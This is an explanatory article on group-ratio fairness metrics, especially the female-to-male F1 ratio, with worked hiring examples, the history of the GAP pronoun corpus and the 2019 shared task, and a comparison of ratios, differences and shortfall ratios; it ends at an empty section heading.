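# Group-ratio fairness metrics such as the female-to-male F1 ratio: what they can and cannot show about a classifier

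## What is a group-ratio metric, and how is the female-to-male F1 ratio computed?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and non-spam emails or qualified and unqualified job applicants. Developers test it on cases whose right answers they already know and summarize the results as a score. A group-ratio metric divides the classifier's score on one group of people, such as women, by its score on another, such as men. A ratio of 1 means the two scores are equal, and a ratio of 0.9 means the first group's score is 90% of the second's.

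A group-ratio metric can be computed from any score. The best-known choice in language processing is F1. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduced the female-to-male F1 ratio (F/M F1 ratio for short), along with a test corpus of English pronouns. F1 is calculated from four counts of right and wrong answers.

### The four counts

Suppose a company has a program that reads job applications and marks each applicant as qualified or not qualified. To test it, recruiters interview 200 women and 200 men and decide for themselves who is qualified. Their decisions serve as the true labels. "Qualified" is the positive class, which only means the class the program is meant to detect.

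Each applicant falls into one of four categories, depending on how the recruiters and the program each classified them. The numbers of applicants in the four categories make up the confusion matrix.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, and the program agrees | 60 | 72 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, but the program says no | 20 | 8 |
| False positives (FP): not qualified, but the program says yes | 20 | 20 |
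| True negatives (TN): not qualified, and the program agrees | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

In each group, 80 of the 200 applicants are qualified. The share of a group's examples that are actually positive is called its prevalence, or base rate, so the prevalence is 0.40 for both women and men. The program makes the same number of mistakes on unqualified applicants in both groups, but it misses 20 qualified women and only 8 qualified men.

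Three rates describe this more exactly.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, TP/(TP+FN). It is 60/80 = 0.750 for women and 72/80 = 0.900 for men.

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, TP/(TP+FP). It is 60/80 = 0.750 for women and 72/92 = 0.783 for men. Both groups have 20 false positives, but precision is slightly higher for men because they have more true positives (72 versus 60).

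The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive, FP/(FP+TN). It is 20/120 = 0.167 in both groups.

### From the counts to the ratio

F1 rolls precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is only 0.18, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to have a good F1.

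With the counts from the table, the calculation takes three steps:

1. F1 for women: 2×60 / (2×60 + 20 + 20) = 120/160 = 0.750
2. F1 for men: 2×72 / (2×72 + 20 + 8) = 144/172 = 0.837
3. F/M F1 ratio: 0.750 / 0.837 = 0.896

The program's F1 on women is thus about 90% of its F1 on men. (If the men's F1 were 0, the ratio would have no value at all.)

Webster and colleagues used the same calculation but defined the groups differently. Their "feminine" and "masculine" examples are passages containing a feminine or a masculine pronoun, and the classifier has to decide whether the pronoun refers to a given named person. They divided the feminine score by the masculine score and called the result "Bias".

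### True negatives and the choice of positive class

The formula for F1 does not include TN. In a constructed example from the tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), TP stays at 90 and FP and FN stay at 10 each while TN grows from 0 to 10,000. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, rises from 0.818 to 0.998, but F1 stays at 0.900.

Leaving true negatives out of F1 can be good or bad. Suppose another 1,000 women apply who are plainly unqualified, and the program correctly rejects them all. The women's accuracy rises from 0.800 to 0.967, and the ratio of women's accuracy to men's rises from 0.930 to 1.124, though the program is no better at recognizing a qualified woman. The F/M F1 ratio stays at 0.896, which seems more sensible. But if the women's true negatives in the original table were cut from 100 to 10, the F1 ratio would also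 stay the same, even though the program would now wrongly pass 20 of 30 unqualified women, a false positive rate of 0.667 against the men's 0.167.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so whether it suits a task depends on whether they matter. *F* (2020), a paper on making the F-measure easier to interpret, says leaving them out is reasonable in document search, where they are irrelevant documents that weren't retrieved, and in fraud detection, where they are a huge number of legitimate transactions. It gives medical diagnosis as a counterexample, because correct results for healthy people can matter too. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) raises the same problem for language models that grade other models' output. A grader that is excellent at identifying positives but poor at identifying negatives can still have a high F1.

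F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If the hiring program were used to weed out unsuitable applicants, the natural positive class would be "not qualified" instead of "qualified". Every prediction would stay the same, but the old true negatives would become true positives, and the false positives and false negatives would trade places. F1 would then be 200/240 = 0.833 for women and 200/228 = 0.877 for men, and the ratio would rise from 0.896 to 0.950. The effect on a single F1 score can be much larger. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, where positives are rare, the swap raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984.

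The choice of positive class can even change which group scores higher. For example, suppose a different program finds 50 of the 80 qualified women and wrongly passes 5 unqualified women, but finds 78 of the 80 qualified men and wrongly passes 40 unqualified men. The F/M F1 ratio is 0.94 if the positive class is "qualified" and 1.10 if it is "not qualified". An F1 ratio is therefore close to meaningless unless the positive class is stated.

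Macro-F1 removes the dependence on which class is called positive by averaging the F1 scores from both choices. In the original example, it is 0.792 for women and 0.857 for men, a ratio of 0.924. This is only a partial fix because each of the two F1 scores still shifts with prevalence, as *Balanced Accuracy* notes.

### Other ratios in the family

Many other metrics are related to the F/M F1 ratio, and nearly all of them can be computed from the confusion matrix. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) write all their group measures as ratios of this kind, though they note that researchers also use differences. They call the F1 ratio "balanced group F1". Of the 21 recent studies they surveyed, 11 compared recall between groups, 10 compared the rate of positive decisions, and only one compared F1.

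The hiring example gives these values:

| Score | Worked out among | Women | Men | Women/men | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | everyone | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.930 | yes |
| F1 | everyone but the true negatives | 0.750 | 0.837 | 0.896 | yes |
| Recall | the qualified | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.833 | yes |
| False negative rate | the qualified | 0.250 | 0.100 | 2.500 | yes |
| False positive rate | the unqualified | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.000 | yes |
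| Precision | those the program picks | 0.750 | 0.783 | 0.958 | yes |
| Selection rate | everyone | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.870 | no |

All seven ratios come from the same 400 decisions, and they range from 0.833 to 2.5. Part of that spread arises because a high score is good for some metrics and bad for others. A ratio below 1 means that the program does worse on women for accuracy, F1, recall and precision, but better on women for the two error rates.

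The rest of the spread comes from the second column. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures along these lines. Recall and the error rates measure how the program treated people with a given true status, which is roughly the applicant's point of view. Precision measures how often the program was right about the people it shortlisted, which is what matters to an employer reading the shortlist. Accuracy and F1 mix both kinds of information, and the survey classes them as "performance-based" measures.

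*The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2020), which reexamines the pronoun corpus, replaces the F1 ratio with a ratio of accuracies. It computes accuracy only on passages where one of the candidate names is correct. Every such passage is an actual positive, so this accuracy is the same quantity as recall in the table above.

Unlike the other measures, the selection rate can be computed without knowing who is really qualified. It is the share of a group that gets a positive decision, (TP+FP) divided by everyone in the group. The "four-fifths" threshold in US employment law applies to the selection-rate ratio. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a critique of gender-bias testing in language processing, distinguishes measures that need "gold labels", meaning the correct answers, from those that need only the model's predictions.

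The selection-rate ratio needs no labels, so the company could compute it for this morning's applicants. It couldn't compute the F1 ratio until somebody had interviewed them. But the selection-rate ratio doesn't show whether the decisions were right. If the program picked 92 women by lottery, the ratio would be 1.00, even though only about 37 of them would be qualified.

Measures that use labels are only as good as the labels. If the recruiters underrate women, some of the women counted as false positives are correct picks, and the first six rows of the table are all inaccurate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for fairness testing, warns that when data carry historical biases, the original labels may be of little use for measures that compare true and false positive rates.

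There is no agreed rule about which group's score is the numerator. Barr and colleagues just number the groups 1 and 2. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, divides the "unprivileged" group's rate by the "privileged" group's. It has built-in ratios for several error rates and the selection rate, but not for F1.

With three or more groups, the ratio usually compares the highest and lowest scores. Suppose the company also tests the program on applicants who gave no gender, and F1 for them is 0.700. The highest score divided by the lowest is 0.837/0.700 = 1.196. This is the max-min ratio, one of the summaries that Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) collect in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Others divide the lowest by the highest, as Fairlearn does with selection rates, so that the ratio can't exceed 1. For F1, this gives 0.700/0.837 = 0.836.

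Either way, the ratio leaves out information. The women's score of 0.750 does not affect the result, because it lies between the other two. The ratio also no longer shows which group did worst, even with only two groups, since a value of 0.896 could mean that women trail men or that men trail women. It therefore makes sense to print the group scores next to it. When the aim is a minimum standard of service for everybody, Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* recommends also reporting the worst group's score, and gives speech recognition as an example.

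### Three meanings of "bias"

Webster and colleagues called their ratio "Bias", and the name is common in later work. The word has at least three meanings in this field, which are worth distinguishing.

In the first usage, bias is a gap in scores between groups. Lum and colleagues note that people call a model "biased" when it performs substantively differently for some groups than for others. They write "performance disparities" instead because they find the term "bias" too overloaded.

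The second meaning comes from statistics and concerns an estimator, that is, a rule for working out an unknown quantity from a sample. An estimator is biased if it is off on average, over many samples. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too heavy is biased in this sense. One that wobbles around the right weight is imprecise, but not biased. The two meanings can collide in a single sentence, because a measure of the score gap may itself be a biased estimator. Lum and colleagues show that this is true of the max-min ratio and the other common summaries they examine: on average these exaggerate the gap, most of all when some groups are small. (Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use "statistical bias" a little differently, for predictions that deviate systematically from the observed data.)

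The third meaning, and the one most people outside the field have in mind, is unjust treatment, which is a moral judgment rather than a quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the fairness of algorithms is likewise fairness in the ordinary sense rather than a special technical notion, and people disagree about what it requires.

The F/M F1 ratio measures bias in the first sense only. In the hiring example, 0.896 describes the program's results on those 400 applicants, and it would take a statistical analysis to judge whether another 400 would give a similar number. Whether the company wrongs the women it turns down is a moral question. The answer depends on things outside the confusion matrix, such as what the job is, what the program bases its decisions on and what happens to the people it rejects.

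Stinson (2025) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical bias can result in morally important bias, so a technical flaw is not necessarily innocent. But Fazelpour and Danks point out that some statistically biased behavior is morally unproblematic, and that some statistically unbiased predictions are morally unacceptable. Similarly, the presence or absence of a score gap does not settle whether a classifier is fair. Suppose the company closed its gap by having the program use each applicant's gender to apply a lower bar to women, until both F1 scores were 0.837. The ratio would be 1, but people could still disagree about whether the company was treating its applicants fairly.

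## Where did the female-to-male F1 ratio come from, and what has it found?

The female-to-male F1 ratio comes from work on coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A program that extracts facts from a biography must do this to attach the facts to the right people, and pronouns make it hard. In an example that Webster and colleagues took from Wikipedia, a curler named Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". "She" refers to Fujisawa, though the grammar also allows Motohashi.

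The standard test data of the time contained mostly masculine pronouns. OntoNotes, the largest and most widely used coreference corpus, has over 2,000 gendered pronouns in its test portion, and fewer than a quarter of them are feminine. A program can therefore do badly on feminine pronouns and still score well overall. If a quarter of the pronouns are feminine, and the program gets 80% of the masculine ones right but only 60% of the feminine ones, it still gets 75% right overall. Developers had traditionally not tracked the two separately. Webster and colleagues built a corpus with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, called it GAP (for "gendered ambiguous pronouns"), and scored each half separately.

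### How Webster and colleagues built GAP

GAP takes its passages from Wikipedia, where fewer than 15% of biographical pages are about women. Software searched for short passages containing two names and a nearby pronoun that could refer to either. It found nine passages with masculine pronouns for every one with a feminine pronoun, so GAP oversamples the feminine passages until the numbers match. Many of the feminine pronouns referred to characters in film and television, so the two halves of GAP are equal in size but may differ in subject matter.

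Next, three human raters judged each of 8,604 passages, choosing between five answers: the first name, the second name, neither, both, or not sure. All three agreed on 73% of the passages, and two agreed on another 25%. Webster and colleagues discarded the few passages with no majority, along with those where the answer was "both" or "not sure". This upset the gender balance again, because "both" was a common answer for feminine passages, where the two names were often one woman's stage name and married name. They discarded masculine passages to restore the 1:1 ratio.

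The finished corpus has 4,454 passages. The pronoun refers to the first of the two names in 1,979 of them, to the second in 1,985, and to neither in 490. Each passage provides two yes/no questions, one per name, which makes 8,908 pronoun-name pairs. Webster and colleagues set aside 4,000 pairs for development and 4,000 for testing, with 1,000 feminine and 1,000 masculine passages in each set, and kept the remaining 908 pairs for tuning.

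### How an answer becomes a true or false positive

The positive class in GAP is "the pronoun refers to this name". Coreference programs usually don't answer that question directly. They sort the names, pronouns and other expressions in a text into clusters, with one cluster for each person or thing. To score a passage, one finds the cluster that contains the pronoun and checks which of the two names are in it. For the Fujisawa passage there are four possible results:

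| Names the program groups with "she" | Fujisawa (correct) | Motohashi (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa only | true positive | true negative |
| Motohashi only | false negative | false positive |
| Both | true positive | false positive |
| Neither | false negative | true negative |

When a program picks the wrong name, F1 counts both a false positive and a false negative, but when it picks no name, F1 counts only a false negative. Suppose a program is given 100 passages, each with one correct name. It picks the right name in 60, the wrong name in 30, and no name in the other 10. That gives 60 true positives, 30 false positives and 40 false negatives, so F1 is 120/190 = 0.632. If the program instead picked wrong names in those last 10 passages, F1 would fall to 120/200 = 0.600, even though it would still have picked the right name in 60 passages.

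In the 490 passages where neither name is correct, a program can't get a true positive. If it links the pronoun to one of the names, it gets a false positive. If it correctly links the pronoun to neither, it gets two true negatives, which don't count toward F1.

Webster and colleagues computed F1 for the masculine passages, the feminine passages and all passages together. They called the ratio of the feminine score to the masculine score "Bias" and described it as "typically less than one". They said they wanted to reward unbiased modeling.

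### Four programs on two test sets

In 2018 Webster and colleagues ran four existing coreference programs on the GAP development set. One, by Heeyoung Lee and colleagues (2013), followed hand-written rules. The other three, by Clark and Manning (2015), Wiseman and colleagues (2016) and Kenton Lee and colleagues (2017), were neural networks. They also scored all four programs on the pronouns in OntoNotes. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100, as is usual in this literature.

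| Program | GAP: masculine | GAP: feminine | GAP: F/M ratio | OntoNotes: masculine | OntoNotes: feminine | OntoNotes: F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heeyoung Lee (2013) | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning (2015) | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman (2016) | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 61.9 | 58.0 | 0.94 |
| Kenton Lee (2017) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 68.9 | 51.9 | 0.75 |

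These four programs are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. On GAP, all four did worse on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones, and Webster and colleagues concluded that existing programs favored masculine pronouns.

The OntoNotes columns make that conclusion harder to generalize. Heeyoung Lee's program had a ratio of 0.82 on GAP, the lowest of the four, but 1.12 on OntoNotes, where it was the only one that did clearly better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones. Its masculine score was 7.7 points lower on OntoNotes than on GAP, and its feminine score was 7.7 points higher.

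Kenton Lee's program, by contrast, had the best ratio of the four on GAP and the worst on OntoNotes. Its masculine score was nearly the same on both, but its feminine score was 10.3 points lower on OntoNotes. A developer who wanted the program with the most equal scores would have chosen it based on GAP but not OntoNotes.

Webster and colleagues found the 0.75 unsurprising, given how many of the examples in OntoNotes are masculine. That imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the other two neural networks were also trained on OntoNotes and their ratios on it were 0.94 and 0.99. Webster and colleagues left the causes to later work.

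The two test sets differ in several ways that could move the ratio. GAP consists of passages chosen because they are hard, each with two candidates of the same gender, while OntoNotes is a general-purpose corpus in which many pronouns are easier. The scoring differs too, since an OntoNotes pronoun counts as a true positive if its cluster contains at least one correct name, out of possibly many. The feminine score on OntoNotes is also based on few people. Its 1,095 pronoun-name pairs come from only 104 clusters, about ten per cluster, compared with 403 clusters for the masculine score. A program that misidentifies one frequently mentioned woman can therefore lose many pairs at once.

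An F/M F1 ratio depends on both the program and the test set, so it means little without the name of the test set. Kenton Lee's program had a ratio of 0.92 on the GAP development set and 0.89 on the GAP test set, although chance alone could produce a difference of that size with 1,000 passages per gender.

How the task is posed also matters. Webster and colleagues tried several simple rules for comparison, first with all the names in the passage as possible answers and then with only the two marked ones.

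| Rule for choosing a name | F/M ratio, all names | F/M ratio, two names |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Closest in the sentence structure | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Same grammatical role as the pronoun | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The first row is surprising because a random choice cannot favor men. Webster and colleagues suspected that feminine pronouns in GAP have more distracting names around them, and Kocijan and colleagues later confirmed this by counting the names. When the random rule had only two names to choose from, most of the gap disappeared, and the rule scored higher on feminine passages than on masculine ones.

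### The 2019 shared task

A year later, the first Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence, ran a public competition on GAP. Google provided $25,000 in prizes, and 263 teams entered through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The organizers' overview, *Gendered Ambiguous Pronoun (GAP) Shared Task* (Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2019), appears in the workshop proceedings.

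The organizers ranked the contestants by log loss, not by the F/M F1 ratio. For each passage, contestants submitted probabilities for the first name, the second name and neither. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a program gave to the correct answer. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 on a passage, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.693. The winning log loss was 0.137, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.87.

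That formula does not include gender. The organizers instead encouraged fairness by not revealing that half of the final passages were feminine. For the final round they collected 760 new labeled passages, using much the same methods as for the original GAP, and hid them among 11,599 unlabeled ones to discourage contestants from labeling the test by hand.

When they computed the ratio afterwards, all three prize-winning entries had a ratio of 0.99, with overall F1 scores of 96.2, 95.7 and 95.4. This was a large improvement over the 2018 programs, and it came mostly from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Hardly any team had done anything specific about gender.

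The winner's own paper has a different figure. Attree (2019), in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task*, reported a ratio of 0.97. Both numbers are right. The 0.99 belongs to a combination of 50 models on the competition's new passages, and the 0.97 to a single model on the original GAP test set. Attree gave the following results for that test set:

| | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | F/M ratio | Overall F1 |
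|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 0.98 | 89.7 |
| BERT plus the output of older coreference programs | 94.0 | 91.1 | 0.97 | 92.5 |
| Human raters (estimate) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 0.99 | 96.6 |

From the first row to the second, the ratio gets slightly worse even though both groups' scores improve, the masculine score by 3.2 points and the feminine score by 2.5. Attree pointed this out because a reader looking only at the ratio might think the added component had made the results worse for women. The human estimate is rougher than the other rows because Attree made it by correcting apparent mistakes in the GAP labels and counting them as human error.

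The organizers ran the competition to test the hypothesis that fair datasets would be enough to solve gender bias in language processing. They wrote that the strong results tended to support it.

The evidence for this is weak. The competition gave contestants the two candidate names, a setting in which a simple grammatical rule had already reached 1.00 in 2018, and the original GAP paper had urged researchers not to use the corpus that way. The new passages were also cleaner than the old ones, because the organizers kept only those on which all three raters agreed. The winning programs hadn't learned from balanced data alone, since BERT's training text included Wikipedia, where the GAP search had found nine masculine passages for each feminine one. A fairer test would have been to train the same model on balanced and unbalanced passages and compare the two. The organizers were more careful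 about the task itself, and said that GAP was not solved because the competition had covered only one of its four settings.

*Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (2019), another competition paper, still called the measure "gender bias" and wrote it as B = F/M.

### From the ratio to differences

Researchers still use GAP, but recent work on large language models seems to have largely dropped the ratio. Some researchers now use the corpus only to test pronoun resolution. *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models* (2024) lists one GAP score per model in its table of development results and doesn't split the scores by gender. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) also uses GAP as a targeted test of pronouns, scored with the official GAP software.

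Others still use GAP to study gender but have changed the measure. *DR.GAP* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), short for "Decoupled Reasoning for Gender-Aware Prompting", tested six language models on it. The method puts a worked example with gender-neutral reasoning in front of each question. The paper reports ΔG, where lower is better, but gives no formula for it. The symbol and the size of the values suggest a gap in percentage points between the two genders. For GPT-3.5, ΔG fell from 2.469 to 0.120 with the method. The results tables leave out the masculine and feminine scores, so a reader can't work out the F/M ratio and compare it with 2018.

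As with the earlier reversal, which model looks most biased in these tables depends on the test. Qiu and colleagues also tested the six models on WinoBias, a set of pronoun sentences built around occupational stereotypes. Before any correction, Llama2-Alpaca had the largest gap on GAP (5.466) and the smallest on WinoBias (7.828), while GPT-4o had the smallest on GAP (0.623) and the second largest on WinoBias (40.404). The two tests use different gap measures, so only the rankings can be compared, not the sizes of the gaps.

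*Sports and Women's Sports* (Biester, 2025) also uses F1, but subtracts one group's score from the other's instead of dividing. Biester asked six language models who won the medals in Olympic team events from 1988 to 2021, using 169 women's events and the 169 matching men's events. F1 compares the countries a model names with the real medalists. If a model names three countries and two are right, there are two true positives, one false positive and one false negative, and F1 is 0.667. The bias score is the average F1 on men's events minus the average on women's. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the model did better on men's events.

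When the question specified the men's or women's event, the differences ranged from −0.05 to 0.01, and none was statistically significant. When the question left the gender out, some answers didn't specify it either, and Biester scored these against both the men's and the women's medalists. They matched the men's results better for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.29. For GPT-4o, the difference was −0.01 with the gender stated and 0.28 without it, though only 14% of its answers were of this unlabeled kind. In artistic gymnastics, answers to questions that left the gender out matched the women's results better, with an average difference of −0.32 across the models. The models were about as accurate on women's events as on men's when the gender was stated, but they usually interpreted a question about "rowing" as one about men's rowing. An F/M F1 ratio computed on questions that stated the gender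 would have been close to 1.

Another option is to report both scores without computing a ratio. *Correct-Detect* (2025) does this for sentences with only female or only male pronouns and names. The language models were significantly more accurate on the male sentences. People scored 49.14% on the female sentences and 52.86% on the male ones, which the paper calls very similar. The ratio of those two scores is 0.93, about the same as Kenton Lee's program had on GAP in 2018, when a gap of that size counted as evidence of bias. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) also reports results for male and female pronouns separately, but it measures how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy. One of its models, Gemma-2-9B, did much worse on male pronouns by this measure.

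Outside pronoun resolution, differences are the usual choice in recent work:

- *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, scores legal judgments by the average macro-F1 across groups, the worst group's score and a disparity figure. For applicant gender the disparity was at most 2.4, while for the state being sued it reached 10.6.
- *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, subtracts the share of men rated highly urgent from the share of women. Its threshold for an acceptable gap, fixed in advance, is 0.05.
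- *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), on detecting fake news, compares male and female versions of the same statements using what it describes as three of the most common fairness metrics, all of them defined as differences.

Few of these papers explain why they report a difference between groups rather than a ratio. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) does. It computes a selection-rate ratio for gender but draws no conclusions from it. One group had only 69 documents. Over five training runs, the ratio averaged 3.56 with a standard deviation of 0.73, and for some individual legal articles it was extreme or undefined because a group had few or no positive predictions.

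Some fairness tests still use ratios. *FairLens* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, reports both the gap and the ratio. But its ratios compare how often each group receives an unfavorable label, not the groups' F1 scores.

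## Why divide the scores instead of subtracting them?

A comparison of two groups' F1 scores can use their ratio or their difference. Most recent work uses the difference, usually without giving a reason. Both measures always show the same group scoring higher, but they can differ on how unequal the scores are, and even on which of two classifiers has the more unequal scores.

In the hiring example, F1 was 0.750 for women and 0.837 for men. The F/M F1 ratio is 0.896 and the difference is −0.087, or 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. One follows from the other:

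ratio = 1 + difference / men's F1 = 1 − 0.087/0.837 = 0.896

Dividing the women's score by the men's measures the gap relative to the men's score. The same gap therefore gives a ratio closer to 1 when both scores are higher.

| Women's F1 | Men's F1 | F/M ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 0.9025 | 0.950 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.90 | 5.0 |
| 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.947 | 5.0 |

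Division works best when each score is a share of a fixed group of people. Recall is the share of qualified people the program finds, so the recall ratio of 0.833 in the hiring example means that from equally large pools of qualified women and men, the program finds about 83 women for every 100 men. The F1 ratio can't be read this way because F1's denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, changes with the program's predictions.

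The zero point of F1 is also somewhat arbitrary. A program that passes every applicant without reading the applications gets an F1 of 160/280 = 0.571 for both women and men. If we subtract 0.571 from each group's score, women have 0.179 and men have 0.266. The ratio drops from 0.896 to 0.67, while the difference stays at 8.7 points.

### Range, zeros and undefined values

The difference between two F1 scores ranges from −1 to 1, with equality in the middle at 0. The female-to-male ratio ranges from 0 to infinity, with equality at 1. If the classifier's F1 score is lower for women, the ratio falls between 0 and 1, but if it is lower for men, the ratio can take any value above 1.

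When scores are near zero, a small change in the results can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a program looks for a rare qualification that 50 women and 50 men have. It never selects anyone unqualified, but it finds only one of the 50 women, so the women's F1 is 2/51 = 0.039. The female-to-male ratio is 1 if the program also finds one man, but 0.51 if it finds two.

| Qualified men found | Men's F1 | Difference | F/M ratio |
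|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.039 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.077 | −0.038 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.113 | −0.074 | 0.35 |

Each additional man moves the difference by just under 4 points. The extreme ratios in the legal-document study arose in much the same way.

If a group has no actual positives and the classifier predicts none, its F1 is 0/0, so both the ratio and the difference are undefined. The ratio is also undefined when the men's F1 is zero.

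### Turning the ratio upside down

The hiring program's F/M ratio is 0.896 and its M/F ratio is 1.116. The women's score is therefore 10.4% lower than the men's, and the men's score is 11.6% higher than the women's. Both percentages describe the same gap, but they differ because the first is a percentage of the men's score and the second is a percentage of the women's.

The mismatch grows with the gap between the two scores, and it makes average ratios misleading. Suppose a program has an F/M ratio of 0.5 on one test set and 2 on another. The average is 1.25, so the program seems to do better on women. But the M/F ratios are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so it seems to do better on men.

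Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes it symmetric. Since ln(F/M) = ln F − ln M, swapping the groups changes only the sign. For example, ln 0.896 is −0.110 and ln 1.116 is +0.110. The average of ln 0.5 and ln 2 is 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1. The logarithm doesn't help with zeros, though, because ln 0 is undefined. A difference doesn't need a logarithm, because swapping the groups already changes only its sign.

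### The shortfall ratio

There is a second way to turn the comparison around, and logarithms don't help with it. Instead of asking how far each group's score is from zero, one can ask how far it is from perfect. That distance is the shortfall:

1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the hiring example, the shortfall (1 − F1) is 40/160 = 0.250 for women and 28/172 = 0.163 for men. The women's F1 is about 10% lower than the men's, but their shortfall is 54% larger, so the size of the relative gap depends on which measure is divided. Subtracting also avoids this ambiguity, because the difference is 8.7 points for both measures.

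Whether the gender disparity on the GAP corpus has shrunk depends on the measure. Kenton Lee's program, the best of the four from 2018, scored 67.2 on masculine pronouns and 62.2 on feminine ones. A single model of the 2019 winner's design scored 94.0 and 91.1. The F/M ratio rose from about 0.92 to 0.97 and the gap fell from 5.0 points to 2.9, so the disparity shrank by both measures. But the ratio of the shortfalls from 100 rose from 37.8/32.8 = 1.15 to 8.9/6.0 = 1.48, so by that measure the disparity grew.

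Those two results come from different parts of GAP, the development set and the test set. Attree also lists the older program's scores on the test set, so the programs can be compared on the same passages. The last two columns below are calculated from the listed scores.

| Result on the GAP test set | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | F/M ratio | Gap in points | Shortfall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
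| Kenton Lee's program | 67.7 | 60.0 | 0.89 | 7.7 | 1.24 |
| RefReader | 72.8 | 71.4 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| BERT alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 0.98 | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| Winner's design, single model | 94.0 | 91.1 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.48 |
| Human raters (estimate) | 97.2 | 96.1 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.39 |

The two ratios still conflict from the first row to the fourth, with the F/M ratio moving toward 1 and the shortfall ratio moving away from it. Both trends are real. The newer model closed 81% of the gap between the masculine score and 100, and 78% of the gap for the feminine score. Both groups gained a lot, but the remaining errors are split less evenly between them.

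The 1.48 is shaky, however, because it divides two small numbers. When Attree combined many models of the same design, the scores on these passages were 95.1 and 94.7, a shortfall ratio of only 1.08. (Those scores may be slightly flattering, since Attree used the same passages to decide when to stop training.)

Small shortfalls also make a rounded F/M ratio hard to interpret. The winning entry of the 2019 competition had a ratio of 0.99. *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* lists its overall F1 of 96.2 but not the two groups' scores. If the overall score is about halfway between them, an F/M ratio that rounds to 0.99 could correspond to a shortfall ratio from about 1.1 to 1.5.

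### Why F1 ratios drift toward 1

The table contains an unusually clear example of drift. Between Kenton Lee's program and BERT alone, the masculine shortfall fell from 32.3 to 9.2 and the feminine shortfall from 40.0 to 11.4. Both fell by about 71.5%, so the shortfall ratio stayed at 1.24, but the F/M ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.98.

The algebra is short. If the men's shortfall is s and the women's is k times as large, then

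F/M = (1 − ks) / (1 − s)

As s approaches zero, this approaches 1 for any fixed k. With k = 1.5, for example:

| Men's F1 | Women's F1 | F/M ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.944 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.990 | 1 |

F1 also can't exceed 1, so if both groups score at least 0.95, the ratio must be between 0.95 and 1.053. A developer can therefore bring the ratio closer to 1 just by making the program better at the task, without considering gender.

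This makes it risky to compare the ratios of a weak program and a strong one. RefReader, a 2019 program by Liu and colleagues that had to find the candidate names by itself, has an F/M ratio of 0.98, the same as BERT alone. But RefReader's feminine shortfall is only 5% larger than its masculine one, while BERT's is 24% larger.

Subtracting the scores doesn't prevent the drift, as the last column shows. The shortfall ratio has the opposite weakness. It is only 1.06 for F1 scores of 0.05 and 0.10, though one score is half the other, and it is 2 for scores of 0.998 and 0.999, which differ by only 0.001.

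### The arguments for each side

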